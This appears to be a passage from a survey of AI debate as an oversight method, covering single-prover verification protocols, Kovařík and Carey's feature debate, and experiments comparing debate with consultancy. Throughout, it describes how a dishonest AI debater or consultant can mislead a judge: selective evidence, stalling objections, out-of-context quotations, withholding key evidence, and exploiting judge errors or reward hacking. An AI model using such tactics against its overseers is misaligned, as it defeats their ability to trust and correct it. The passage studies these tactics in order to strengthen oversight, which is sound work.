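Spot checks alone would not stop Alice from answering the wrong questions. She could hand over 10,000 correct answers to easy questions that have nothing to do with the task. She could also wait until the judge picks the positions to check, and then make sure that only those answers are right. The simplest protocol for robust computations prevents both:

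1. Alice runs the whole computation and lists every question it asks, with the answer. She sends the judge a short fingerprint of the list, computed with a cryptographic hash function.
2. She proves that she knows a list with this fingerprint and that the computation, when it takes its answers from the list, asks exactly the listed questions and outputs yes.
3. The judge picks $2/\varepsilon$ positions at random. Alice reveals those entries and shows that they match the fingerprint.
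4. The judge puts each revealed question to the oracle and rejects Alice's claim if any answer differs from hers.

For the second step, Alice can use a standard cryptographic proof that stays short no matter how long the computation is. Such proofs normally fail when a computation queries an oracle, but here the computation takes all the oracle's answers from the list. The judge queries the oracle only at the end, to check a sample of the list.

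If $\varepsilon$ is 1 percent, the judge asks 200 questions and a false claim survives about 13 percent of the time. Repeating the protocol lowers this rate. The fingerprint commits Alice to one list only if she can't compute a second list with the same fingerprint, so the protocol is secure only against provers with limited computing time.

Chen and colleagues also give protocols that work against a prover with unlimited time. The table gives the number of oracle queries for their four protocols. In the first two rows, the judge accepts a false claim with probability at most $2^{-\sigma}$, and $\widetilde{O}$ hides logarithmic factors.

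| Requirement | Secure against | Can later questions depend on earlier answers? | Judge's oracle queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$-robust computation | any prover | no | $O(\sigma/\varepsilon)$ |
| $\varepsilon$-robust computation | any prover | yes, in $d$ levels | $\widetilde{O}(\sigma d/\varepsilon)$ |
| $\varepsilon$-robust computation | polynomial-time provers | yes | $O(1/\varepsilon)$ |
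| low-degree oracle | polynomial-time provers | yes | 1 |

The factor $d$ in the second row appears because the judge must also confirm that Alice is answering the right questions. If a question depends on earlier answers, the judge must also spot-check those answers, and so on down to the first level. These checks guarantee only that Alice's answers agree with some list close to the true one. Alice could switch between several such lists, so she has to send a checksum of each level in advance, which only one nearby list can match.

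Protecting against unlimited provers also takes computing time. The judge's work in the first two rows includes a term proportional to $\varepsilon \ell D$, where $\ell$ is the number of questions and $D$ is the depth of the circuit. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, the number of questions to people doesn't grow with $\ell$, but the judge's computing time does.

Zhang and colleagues point out that these protocols treat human judgments as correct by definition, whereas real people may make mistakes when checking. Each additional check therefore gives an honest prover's true claim another chance to be rejected. If each check wrongly fails 2 percent of the time, an honest Alice passes all 459 checks about once in 10,000 attempts. With an error rate of 0.1 percent, she passes them all 63 percent of the time. A judge could tolerate a few failures, but then the computation has to be robust to clearly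 more errors than the people checking it make.

### Polynomial oracles and signed answers

The protocol in the last row of the table also works for fragile computations, but only if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial that the judge can query at any point, as in the proof of IP = PSPACE. Alice commits to one polynomial that encodes her questions and another that encodes the answers. If she changes even one answer, the second polynomial is wrong at almost every point. The judge picks a random point, asks Alice for both values there, and queries the oracle once. With a million questions, an oracle of degree 100 and $2^{128}$ possible points, the judge misses a lie with probability below 1 in $10^{30}$.

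This could work for a database, since a standard construction turns any table of bits into such a polynomial. But the value at a random point generally depends on the whole table, so someone the judge trusts has to compute it. The approach doesn't work for people, who can't answer questions about the points in between. Chen and colleagues describe it as a first step toward oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

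Chiesa and colleagues found another way around the impossibility by having whoever answers a query digitally sign the answer. Alice then proves that she has a complete record of the computation with a valid signature on every answer, and the judge doesn't need to query the oracle. The computation doesn't have to be robust, but the judge has to trust the signer.

This suits a laboratory that signs its test results. It doesn't reduce the work of human oversight, because Alice can't sign her prediction of a person's answer with that person's signature. For a computation with 10,000 human judgments, she would have to get all 10,000 from people.

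### Robustness compared with stability

Robustness resembles the stability that prover-estimator debate requires, in that both favor conclusions that survive small errors. But robustness depends on the number of wrong answers over the whole computation, while stability depends on how the probability of a wrong conclusion compares with the probabilities of wrong subclaims at each level.

If there is only one level, with $q$ subclaims, robustness limits the stability parameter $\rho$. Suppose the conclusion is wrong only when more than $\varepsilon q$ answers are wrong. Then the average number of wrong answers is at least $\varepsilon q$ times the probability of a wrong conclusion. This average is also at most $q$ times the error probability of the least reliable answer, so $\rho$ is at most $1/\varepsilon$.

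The converse is false, as it was for the Lipschitz condition. If only one of 12 subclaims matters, $\rho$ has its best possible value, 1, but changing the answer to that subclaim changes the conclusion.

An argument with several levels can be fairly stable at each level but not very robust overall. In the three-level argument about the drug, eight of 12 claims support each conclusion and $\rho$ is 4 throughout. Two wrong studies change the final conclusion, two wrong claims change the verdict on a study, and two wrong answers change each of those claims. Eight wrong answers among the 1,728 at the bottom can therefore change the final conclusion, and a judge would have to check roughly 750 answers at random to have a 99 percent chance of finding a wrong one. Neither condition can replace the other without a proof that it can for the kind of argument in question.

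### The case for keeping the opponent

Irving and Simon Marshall, of the UK AI Security Institute, objected to single-prover proposals before these protocols existed. *How to Avoid Debate* quotes their 2025 argument that "in order to be relevant to AI safety, an interactive proof result must relativize", because the judge's knowledge comes from people, who can be questioned like an oracle but not written out as a formula. Debate between two AIs meets this requirement without restricting the computation or the oracle. Chen and colleagues accept the requirement, but their single-prover protocols meet it only in special cases. The impossibility result shows that a single prover will always need some restriction on the computation or the oracle.

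That restriction excludes the example they use to introduce the problem, a contract that is acceptable only if every passage is correct. If one passage in 10,000 is bad, a single false answer about it turns a "no" into a "yes", so the computation isn't robust.

Their suggestion of asking several people about each passage and taking the majority protects against accidental errors, but not against a dishonest Alice, who can put all her false answers in the same passage. With nine people per passage, she needs to falsify five answers out of 90,000, an even smaller fraction than one in 10,000. An honest Bob would point to the bad passage.

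The relativization argument applies only when the answer depends on people or some other black box. If software can settle every step, IP = PSPACE applies, and a single prover may be enough.

Chen and colleagues haven't tested their protocols on AI models, and they leave open which realistic oversight tasks are robust. They assume the judge has a description of the computation and lacks only the computing power to carry it out. They also leave open how a single prover could convince a judge who doesn't know how to do the task at all.

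## What the theorems predict about tasks

Suppose one AI writes a large change to a program and a second AI reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The author traces the function on that input and defends the value. The reviewer objects that a library function in the trace doesn't behave as the author assumes. The author cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the documentation is for a different version than the program uses. A person can now look up the version and decide the debate without understanding the program.

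Brown-Cohen and colleagues give this example in their paper on prover-estimator debate. The person couldn't have reviewed the program alone but could check a version number, which neither AI could fake. The reviewer knew where the fault was, and the debate took several turns because each objection had an answer. If a task lacks any of these properties, the theorems give a reason to expect less from debate.

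### Six predictions

The last column of the table separates what the authors claim from what follows only with further assumptions about real models and judges.

| Task | Expected result | What would count against it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge can decide alone, or a single AI can supply a certificate the judge can check | Little gain over the judge alone or open consultancy | Debate gains as much here as on tasks without certificates | Inference from Irving and colleagues; *How to Avoid Debate* claims that one AI is enough in special cases |
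| Checking the whole is costly, but checking one step is cheap | A gain that lasts as problems get longer | The honest debater names the faulty step and the judge still does no better | Brown-Cohen and colleagues claim it for ideal debaters; inference for language models |
| Debaters reveal evidence they can't fake | A gain that shrinks if they can fake it | The gain is as large when debaters can invent quotations | Irving and colleagues claim that debate needs such evidence; the size of the effect is an inference |
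| Objections have answers, which have objections in turn | Further rounds help here, but not where the judge can check the first objection | Further rounds help equally in both cases | Inference from Irving and colleagues |
| The honest debater knows the answer is wrong but can't find the flaw | Debate fails if the rules require it to name the flaw | Honest debaters win as often as when they can find it | Claimed by Barnes and Christiano and by Brown-Cohen and colleagues |
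| The conclusion rests on many pieces of evidence, not a fragile chain | Better results than for chains, if neither side can find the flaw | Chains of similar difficulty do as well | Brown-Cohen and colleagues and Li and colleagues claim it for their own protocols; inference for ordinary debates |

A certificate makes the second AI unnecessary only if the first one has a reason to show it. A consultant defending a correct Sudoku solution will show the filled grid. An input on which a program fails is just as easy to check, but a consultant defending the program has no reason to mention it, while a critic does. On programming tasks, a single critique should therefore help the judge reject wrong programs, and later rounds should add little if the judge can run the program on that input.

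In the circuit debate that Brown-Cohen and colleagues analyze, the judge reads only one more bit when the circuit doubles in size. If real debates behave at all similarly, longer problems should hurt a judge working alone much more than a judge who reads a debate. An experiment needs problems of different lengths to test this.

Two predictions apply to mathematics and code, and they conflict. Debate should help because a long proof is hard to check as a whole but easy to check one step at a time, yet it should fail because a single hidden error can break the proof. The result depends on whether the honest debater can find the wrong step. Unless experimenters record whether it does, a failure on mathematics problems could mean either that the debater never found the error or that it did and the judge ignored it.

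Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention an "optimistic hope" that all relevant problems divide into those that depend precisely on every subclaim, like mathematical proofs, and those that don't, like scientific conclusions from noisy data. The rules could then require debaters to prove any mathematical subclaims in Lean and debate only the rest. A computer would check the long chains of dependent subclaims, for which their protocol works worst. They don't show that problems divide this neatly, and a legal argument or an experimental plan may well contain long chains that nobody can write in Lean.

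The prediction of failure also depends on the debate's rules. Li and colleagues let Bob draw a subclaim at random, so he doesn't have to know which one is false. In most debates between language models, by contrast, a critic who says only that there is a mistake somewhere is unlikely to convince anyone.

### When the judge sees only a few facts

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies debates in which the judge can take in only a small part of the relevant evidence. Its model, called feature debate, describes the world as an infinite list of features, each a number between 0 and 1. The debaters know every feature. The question is about some function of the features, and each debater answers with a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a claim is true.

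In each of $N$ rounds, the debaters each reveal one feature. They don't lie, because the judge can check a feature and punish a false report. At the end, the judge computes the expected value of the function given the features it has seen. Each debater's reward is the distance of its opponent's answer from this value minus the distance of its own.

Debate gives the right answer if that answer depends on at most $N$ features, because either debater alone can reveal all of them. With even one more feature, the error can be as large as the scale allows. Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of question that cause problems for debate.

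In the first, one side needs a longer argument than the other. Suppose a claim is true only if ten conditions all hold. All ten do, but the judge thinks each has a 50 percent chance. In a five-round debate, the honest debater has time to establish only five of them, while the opponent talks about irrelevant features. The judge still gives the claim a probability of only 1 in 32.

Other questions leave the outcome uncertain until the end. If the question is whether an odd number of the ten conditions hold, the same judge stays at 50 percent until it has seen all ten. A judge that expects each condition to hold with only 1 percent probability does worse. If they all hold, its probability for "odd" jumps from 9 percent to 92 percent after the first and falls to 7 percent after the second.

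A dishonest debater can also stall by raising an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution. For example, Bob had to use a turn to answer the passport objection to Bali by mentioning expedited service, which only restored his earlier position. If every such problem takes several facts to explain away, the honest debater runs out of rounds. This supports the prediction about replies to replies, since a debate that ends after one critique would leave the passport objection unanswered.

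Debate does better in this model when the features are independent pieces of evidence, so that each multiplies the odds of the claim by the same factor whatever else the judge has seen. Both debaters reveal their strongest evidence, and the order in which they speak doesn't matter. If they reveal their strongest pieces first, the judge can also bound its error. Suppose there are 20 pieces of evidence and five rounds, and neither side's last piece changes the odds by more than a factor of 1.1. Together, the ten unseen pieces can change the odds by a factor of at most $1.1^{10}$, or about 2.6. If the judge ends at 90 percent, seeing all the evidence would leave it between 78 and 96 percent.

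But debate can mislead the judge even when the pieces of evidence are independent. Suppose 100 weak pieces of evidence each multiply the odds of a claim by 1.1, and five strong pieces each divide them by 3. Starting from even odds, all the evidence together makes the claim 98 percent likely. If each debater shows one piece per round, then after five rounds the judge has seen all five strong pieces but only five of the weak ones, and gives the claim a probability of less than 1 percent. Kovařík and Carey's judge doesn't account for debaters choosing what to show.

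The other favorable case is a question on which some features matter much more than others. Kovařík and Carey let each argument reveal one binary digit of a feature, and they assume that each feature can affect the answer half as much as the one before. If the answer can vary by at most $L$, the error after $N$ rounds is at most

$$\frac{L}{2^{\lfloor\sqrt{N}\rfloor}}$$

which is $L/32$ after 25 rounds. The judge gets close to the truth long before it knows everything.

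The debaters in feature debate can't make general claims. If they could, the honest debater would say that all ten conditions hold, the opponent would have to name one that doesn't, and the judge would only need to check that one. Kovařík and Carey think such claims are critical to the success of debate. In their example, one debater says that a brown patch in a picture is a dog's ear, and the other says it is the collar of a white cat. The debaters narrow the dispute to the color of one pixel, which the judge inspects. So a claim with many conditions is easy to defend if debaters can make general claims and would know which condition fails. It is hard to defend if they can only show facts, or if neither debater knows which condition fails.

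Kovařík and Carey also propose reversing the order in which the debaters speak. If the result changes a lot, the debate probably isn't leading the judge to the truth. This test detects the problem in the case of the judge who swings between 9 and 92 percent, but not in the case of the claim with ten conditions, where the judge is wrong whoever speaks last. Kovařík and Carey don't settle which real debates resemble their favorable cases.

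### Other explanations for a gain

A judge may do better after a debate because the debaters gave it information it lacked, rather than because they found a step for it to check. Elasky and colleagues note that in earlier reading experiments the advantage of debate weakened when the judge could see the passage, which suggests that some of the advantage came from the debaters finding evidence. A consultant who quoted the same sentences might have helped just as much. Experimenters could test this by giving the judge only the quotations from a debate, and then only those a consultant chose. If the judge does equally well with both, competition between the debaters didn't help.

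On a visible task, the judge sees the same evidence as the debaters, but the critic may be better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge can then improve by copying the critic's verdict. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only where the critic had this advantage, but also that the judge had to check the critic's claims. The simplest control for copying is to show the judge the critic's verdict without its argument.

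Copying the critic is also safe only while the critic is trying to help. If a critic who is right 90 percent of the time reverses all its verdicts, a judge who copies it will be wrong 90 percent of the time. But according to the theorems, an honest debater should win even against a dishonest one. Testing this requires critics who argue for the wrong verdict on some questions.

The third explanation concerns training. A model rewarded by a fixed judge gradually learns which mistakes the judge makes, and an opponent can limit the damage by pointing them out. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* attributes the benefit of debate to this effect, which doesn't require the argument to break into steps that are easy to check. It may be enough for the critic to point out that a confident answer never justifies its last line. The benefit could therefore be large on tasks where the complexity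 theorems predict no particular advantage, and absent from any experiment that doesn't train the debaters. Debate can also fail to help, because the critic can learn to exploit the judge too.

All three, along with the mechanism in the theorems, could contribute to the same gain. They matter because they lead to different expectations about new tasks. For example, if the critic is merely a better classifier, debate will stop helping on any task where the critic is no better than the judge, even if the individual steps are easy to check.

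### What a fair test needs

A test of the complexity theorems needs a judge that lacks computation, not just information. Experimenters can use a smaller model as the judge or limit how long the judge reasons. But the theorems also assume that the judge makes no mistakes on a single step, and a small model may be bad at the steps as well as the whole problem. Experimenters should therefore give the judge some disputed steps in isolation and measure how often it decides them correctly. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports gains over consultancy only when the weak judge is above a threshold of capability. Below such a threshold, a null result is little evidence about debate with a competent judge. Small models also may not stand in well for people, as the title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026)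 indicates.

The debaters should also play close to their best, because the theorems describe optimal play. *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* achieves this with a small game in which the judge classifies an image after seeing four of its 36 cells. There are only about 1.4 million ways to choose four cells in order, so a program can search them all for the best move against every reply. Nobody can search every possible argument in ordinary language. Experimenters can instead train the debaters, or let them pick the best of many drafts, and see whether the gain from debate grows or disappears as the debaters get stronger.

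The single-AI control should be open consultancy, with instructions that encourage the consultant to supply evidence the judge can check. Otherwise debate may win only because the consultant did not offer such evidence. The control should also have as much computing power as the debate, for example by using two independent consultants.

Debate gives the judge more material than consultancy when both run for the same number of rounds, as they do in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In three rounds, two debaters make six statements and a consultant makes three. The image study instead gives every protocol the same budget for choosing cells. With text, experimenters could make the information more equal by fixing the total number of words and quotations.

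Experiments also need to control for speaking order. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, both debaters write at the same time in each round, because earlier work had found that judges can favor whoever speaks second. The experimenters also swap the order in which the two arguments appear. Comparing the verdicts under both orders provides Kovařík and Carey's warning sign with little extra work.

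The judge's average accuracy may not reliably predict what a model would learn from its verdicts. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* proves that a small number of wrong verdicts can cause a large error in learning, and that an adversarial debate is sometimes not the best way to learn from a given judge. If the judge is 90 percent accurate under each of two protocols, but its mistakes under one all reward the same kind of wrong answer, a model trained on that protocol's verdicts could learn to give that kind of answer every time.

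## Missing evidence compared with hard reasoning

Until 2024, most of the experimental support for debate came from a single reading test, the QuALITY benchmark. Judges in these experiments could read little or none of the story, so they mainly lacked evidence, whereas the complexity theorems are about hard reasoning. Tasks where the judge can see all the material come closer to testing hard reasoning, and the first experiments on them found little or no gain over the judge working alone. In 2026, however, Elasky and colleagues found that debate beats consultancy on code, logic and math once the judge is capable enough.

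### Arguments on top of excerpts

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to argue about QuALITY passages of around 5,000 words. For each question, the writers defended either the right answer or a tempting wrong one in at most 500 characters and picked one to three supporting excerpts. They earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times as large if that answer was wrong.

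The judges were 194 crowdworkers, who had 90 seconds with the full passage. Depending on the round, they saw the passage alone, the passage with both sides' excerpts, or the passage with both the excerpts and the arguments. Parrish and colleagues report accuracy for three groups of questions, which differ in how the wrong answer was chosen. With the passage alone, judges were right 62.5 to 70.2 percent of the time, depending on the group. The excerpts raised accuracy to between 72.3 and 74.0 percent. When judges also saw the arguments, accuracy was between 67.7 and 71.7 percent.

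The excerpts helped in every group, but accuracy was 2 to 5 points lower when judges also had arguments. Parrish and colleagues took this to mean that the arguments had no clear effect in either direction. Of the 91 judges who answered a survey afterward, 21 said they had mistrusted the arguments and ignored them.

The writers in this experiment never answered each other, and such replies may be what makes a debate useful. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore had new writers add a counterargument to each argument. They kept the best 16 of 32 freelance judges and gave them up to five minutes per judgment. Judges who saw only the passage and excerpts were right 74.8 percent of the time. Those who also read the arguments were right 72.8 percent of the time, and 72.2 percent after reading the counterarguments.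 The other judgments were wrong or abstentions. Stronger incentives to abstain when unsure didn't change the pattern, and none of the differences were statistically significant. Poor writing probably doesn't explain the results, since two raters gave a sample of the arguments an average score above 7 out of 10.

In both experiments, the judges in the baseline already had the evidence both sides had picked out. The experiments therefore tested whether adding arguments to that evidence helps judges, and found that it doesn't.

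### When the judge can't read the story

Michael and colleagues withheld the story from the judge. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop, with a small point penalty for each extra round. Judges got 84 percent of the questions right after human debates and 74 percent after human consultancies, a difference that was just significant (p = 0.04). Judges had almost no basis for guessing at the start; in 91 percent of the debates, their opening estimate was between 45 and 55 percent.

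With GPT-4 in place of the human debaters, the advantage disappeared. Judges were right 78 percent of the time with debate and 80 percent with consultancy. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new text per round as people did, and 35 percent of what it quoted in debates was repetition. It was also unconvincing when it defended wrong answers. Judges were right 87 percent of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74 percent when it defended the right one. When human consultants defended the wrong answer, judges were right 60 percent of the time.

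Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, produced better debates with language models. For each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 drafts, and a second copy without access to the story picked the most persuasive. Human judges reached 88 percent accuracy with debate, compared with 78 percent with consultancy and 60 percent alone. Model judges reached 76, 54 and 48 percent in the same three conditions.

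| Debaters | Judges | Access to the story | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers, one argument per side (2022) | 194 crowdworkers | 90 seconds | 72.3–74.0%, with both sides' excerpts | 67.7–71.7% |
| Writers, with counterarguments (2022) | 16 freelancers | Up to 5 minutes | 74.8%, with both sides' excerpts | 72.2% |
| People (2023) | People | None | 74%, consultancy | 84% |
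| GPT-4 (2023) | People | None | 80%, consultancy | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (2024) | 21 people | None | 60% alone, 78% consultancy | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (2024) | Language model | None | 48% alone, 54% consultancy | 76% |

The amount of text doesn't explain the gains in the last four rows. Michael and colleagues gave a consultant twice as many characters per turn as a debater, and Khan and colleagues capped both debate and consultancy transcripts at 900 words.

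A model judge that read the story itself answered 92.5 percent of the questions correctly, so they weren't hard for it once it had the text. Debate closed about 60 percent of the accuracy gap between guessing and reading the story. That is useful when nobody has time to read the story, but it is little evidence of how debate would do on questions that stay hard after the judge has read everything.

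Khan and colleagues also found that more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, whereas more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. In their debates, extra skill helped the side with the right answer more than the side with the wrong one. Irving and colleagues' central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, seems to hold for these models on this task.

### Quotations the judge can trust

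In both positive studies, software checked the debaters' quotations against the story. Khan and colleagues used software that ignored punctuation and capital letters and marked each quotation as verified or unverified. They told their judges to trust only the verified quotations, but model judges sometimes accepted unverified ones.

Verified quotations serve the same purpose as the input bits in the circuit debate, because the judge can rely on one passage of the story without reading the rest. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story in which that answer is right.

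Verification shows that the quoted words occur in the story, but not what they mean there. A debater could take "he was a hero" from a sentence about how nobody believed he was a hero, and it would still be marked as verified. In a debate, the opponent can quote the whole sentence, but a consultancy has no opponent, so the judge would have to suspect the trick and ask.

An opponent matters even more for claims that no quotation can prove. In one of Parrish and colleagues' examples, a writer states that the story never mentions bounty hunters. Proving this would take the entire text, but a single quotation could refute it. If a capable opponent doesn't produce one, the claim is probably true. The same claim from a lone consultant is very weak evidence, because no opponent has tried to refute it. Kovařík and Carey thought general claims of this kind were critical to debate.

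The transcripts fit this account. Human consultants quoted more of the story per round than the two debaters did together, about 400 characters compared with 360, yet judges still did worse with consultants. Michael and colleagues analyzed consultancies in which the judge chose the wrong answer, and found that in 52 percent of them the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Khan and colleagues put the figure at 74 percent. Competition therefore helped on this task by bringing out evidence that a dishonest expert working alone would have left out.

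The arguments around the quotations may have contributed nothing. Khan and colleagues ran debates with quotations only, with arguments only, and with both. Their model judge was most accurate with quotations only and least accurate with arguments only, in both debate and consultancy. This supports the prediction that debate helps less when debaters can make up their evidence. It also suggests that the arguments mainly help the side with the wrong answer.

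The 2022 and 2024 studies agree more than their titles suggest. In both, judges did better with quotations that the two sides had selected, and adding arguments didn't help further. The studies differ mainly in their baseline. Parrish and colleagues compared debate with a judge who already had both sides' excerpts and could search the story. The later studies compared it with a judge who had no evidence, or evidence from only one side.

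But this can't be the whole explanation. Michael and colleagues' judges could also question the debaters, and they learned the right answer after every debate, so they had a chance to improve. No one in the later studies gave human judges both sides' quotations without the arguments. Arguments may help people more than they help models, though 81 percent of the human judges who answered a survey by Khan and colleagues said they relied mostly on the quotations.

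### Rebuttals made little difference

On QuALITY, Khan and colleagues' model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. Both debaters write at the same time, so after one round neither has replied to the other. Weaker judges became less accurate as the debate went on. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports equal judge accuracy for one-turn and two-turn debates between debaters trained to win.

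The last of these experiments includes a control called double consultancy, in which two consultants each defend one answer. When there is only one turn, the judge sees the same format as in a debate. Judges were still more accurate with models trained to win debates than with models trained as consultants. Competing in training can evidently improve what models say even if they never reply to each other, because they learn what an opponent would exploit.

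These results are consistent with the prediction that further rounds help when objections have answers. They suggest that questions about a short story rarely produce long exchanges, since debaters can present the best quotations in the first round. Human judges may also differ from models here. In a quarter of the mistaken debate judgments that Michael and colleagues analyzed, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either side could expose a lie.

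### Nine tasks with hidden and visible evidence

Kenton and colleagues tested debate on a much wider range of tasks. In their main experiment, Gemini 1.5 Pro did all the debating and consulting. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Each of the nine tasks had 128 questions with two possible answers.

| Task | What the debaters argue about | Prediction it bears on |
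|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, hidden | Science fiction stories | Evidence that debaters can't fake produces a gain |
| BoolQ, hidden | Wikipedia articles | The same, though the judge may already know the facts |
| GPQA with explanations, hidden | Very hard science questions, with an expert's explanation | The same |
| GSM8K, visible | Two short programs for a school math problem | Debate helps if the whole is costly to check but one step is cheap |
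| PrOntoQA, visible | Two chains of deductions from stated premises | The same |
| MMLU, visible | Exam questions in many subjects | Debate adds little if the judge can decide alone or the debaters have no evidence to show |
| TruthfulQA, visible | Questions that invite common misconceptions | The same |
| GPQA, visible | The same science questions, without the explanation | Debate fails if the honest debater can't find the flaw |
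| MMMU, visible | College-level questions with images | Debate helps if a debater can point to something the judge can check |

Kenton and colleagues tested mathematics and code in a single task. They had a model write many short Python programs for each school math problem, then paired one that gives the right number with one that doesn't. Running the programs would give the judge two different numbers without showing which was correct, but the judge can compare each line with the problem.

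Debate beat consultancy on every task, but consultancy with assigned answers is a weak baseline. Every speaker was also limited to 150 words per turn, so a debate gave the judge twice as much argument as a consultancy.

On the three reading tasks, judges that could not see the article also did better with debate than alone, except Gemma 7B, which did no better than when it guessed from the question. So the result from QuALITY extends to factual articles and science, and to other models. Yet every judge, even Gemma 7B, did better when it could read the article than with debate. As in Khan and colleagues' experiment, the judges were able to use the text but lacked access to it.

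**Mathematics, logic and other visible text.** On the five visible tasks without images, whether debate helped depended on the judge. Gemma 7B did better alone than with a debate, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself. GPT-3.5 did better with debate (p = 0.037), and the difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro was not significant (p = 0.1). If debate made no difference, at least one of four independent tests would still reach p = 0.037 about 14 percent of the time. Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges because they are weaker than the debaters but strong enough to follow them. They conclude that debate has a small benefit or none.

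Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could see the images in MMMU, so it served as both debater and judge. Its accuracy with debate did not differ significantly from its accuracy alone (p = 0.11). Because the judge was as capable as the debaters, this experiment hardly tests whether pointing to part of an image helps.

The two versions of GPQA come closest to separating missing evidence from hard reasoning, because they use the same questions. But the expert's explanation, which only one version includes, gives the debaters both text to quote and the answer, which they may not otherwise know. Either could cause a difference in results between the two versions.

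### What open consultancy changes

Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases in which the consultant defended the answer it would have chosen itself. On the reading tasks, the model chose correctly on 88 percent of the questions, and judges were more accurate with this open consultancy than with open debate. A trustworthy expert who quotes the passage is enough for most of these questions, and the opponent is a safeguard for the 12 percent that the model gets wrong.

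On the visible text tasks, where the model chose correctly 84 percent of the time, the strongest judge did about equally well with debate and open consultancy, and weaker judges did better with open consultancy. In a debate, judges were much more likely to notice when the model had chosen the wrong answer, but somewhat more likely to be talked out of the right answer when it had chosen correctly. For training, noticing wrong answers could matter more, since a consultant in this experiment was about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong.

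### A named flaw the judge still missed

The logic task provides the clearest evidence on checking single steps. A PrOntoQA problem supplies premises such as "Fae is a cat" and asks whether a conclusion follows. The wrong answer is a chain of reasoning with "is" and "is not" swapped. An honest debater only has to point to one altered statement, and the judge can compare it with the premises.

Kenton and colleagues read 12 logic debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error of its own, and the losing debater had often identified the flaw. This counts against the prediction about steps that are easy to check.

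This evidence is limited because the judge was wrong in all 12 cases. To measure how much naming a flaw helps, we would also need the debates in which the judge saw the named flaw and decided correctly. The transcripts do show that this judge sometimes failed at single steps, which the theorems assume never happens. The judges in the main experiment also had to answer immediately. Letting them reason first either made no significant difference or lowered their accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suggest that weak judges may then have relied on their own reasoning instead of the debaters' better arguments.

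The 12 TruthfulQA mistakes they read had other causes. In six cases, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose an interpretation that suited its answer. One dispute could not be settled without outside information. More skill at checking steps would not have helped much in these cases.

### Other early tests on visible tasks

Khan and colleagues had already tried debate on ten benchmarks with GPT-4 as both debaters and judge. On every benchmark except TruthfulQA, the judge was less accurate with debate than GPT-4 was with the best ordinary prompting method. Debates between GPT-4 models did not make a weaker judge, Claude 2, more accurate on MMLU. On GPQA, the debaters seemed to know too little to make a persuasive case for either side.

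Their debaters also tended to concede. A model that had to defend a wrong answer in mathematics might admit the error it had just introduced, probably because its developers had trained it to be honest. Concessions show the judge who is wrong, so they should make debate look better than it is and can't explain why it failed to help. But they mean that the judge rarely faced a debater determined to deceive it, which is the case the theorems are about.

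A small experiment on GSM8K with different models gave results similar to those of Kenton and colleagues. It used 100 problems, each with a wrong answer and a false proof, and combined four judges with seven debaters in single-turn debates. Debate was only slightly better than consultancy and didn't consistently beat the judge alone. More persuasive debaters had made judges more accurate on QuALITY, but they did not on GSM8K. Both Llama judges ranked GPT-4o the least persuasive of the seven debaters, although it was one of the strongest models. Rewarding debaters for persuading such judges would give them little incentive to argue well.

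*GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates* also reports negative results on visible question answering for models without further training. Together with the GSM8K experiment, this makes it unlikely that Kenton and colleagues' findings were specific to the Gemini models. But these experiments all used similar benchmarks, so they have the same weaknesses as tests of the theory.

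### Problems of three steps

In one math problem that Kenton and colleagues use as an illustration, Joy reads 8 pages in 20 minutes, and the task is to find how many hours she needs for 120 pages. The solution takes three operations: 120 ÷ 8 = 15 groups of pages, 15 × 20 = 300 minutes, and 300 ÷ 60 = 5 hours. A judge who can check one of these operations can almost certainly do all three.

Suppose a judge checks each step of a solution correctly 99 percent of the time. Alone, it checks a three-step solution without error 97 percent of the time. In an ideal debate it has to check only the disputed step, so its accuracy rises to 99 percent, and debate adds at most 2 points. With a 100-step solution, the judge alone would check every step correctly only 37 percent of the time, and an ideal debate could add 62 points.

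A gain of 2 points would be hard to detect in these experiments, because with 128 questions and an accuracy of 97 percent, the sampling error is about 3 points in either direction. The theorems are compatible with no measurable gain on a problem like Joy's.

Real judges were less accurate than this, which leaves more room for improvement. But if a judge gets a three-step problem wrong, it probably finds the individual steps hard or misreads the question, and narrowing the dispute to one step fixes neither.

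Exam questions about facts fit the theory even less well. A judge may not know whether a certain treaty came before a certain war, but answering that question takes no long calculation. If the debaters give different dates and have no source to quote, the judge can only guess which of them is lying. GPQA questions may well require longer reasoning, but the debaters often lacked the knowledge to carry it out.

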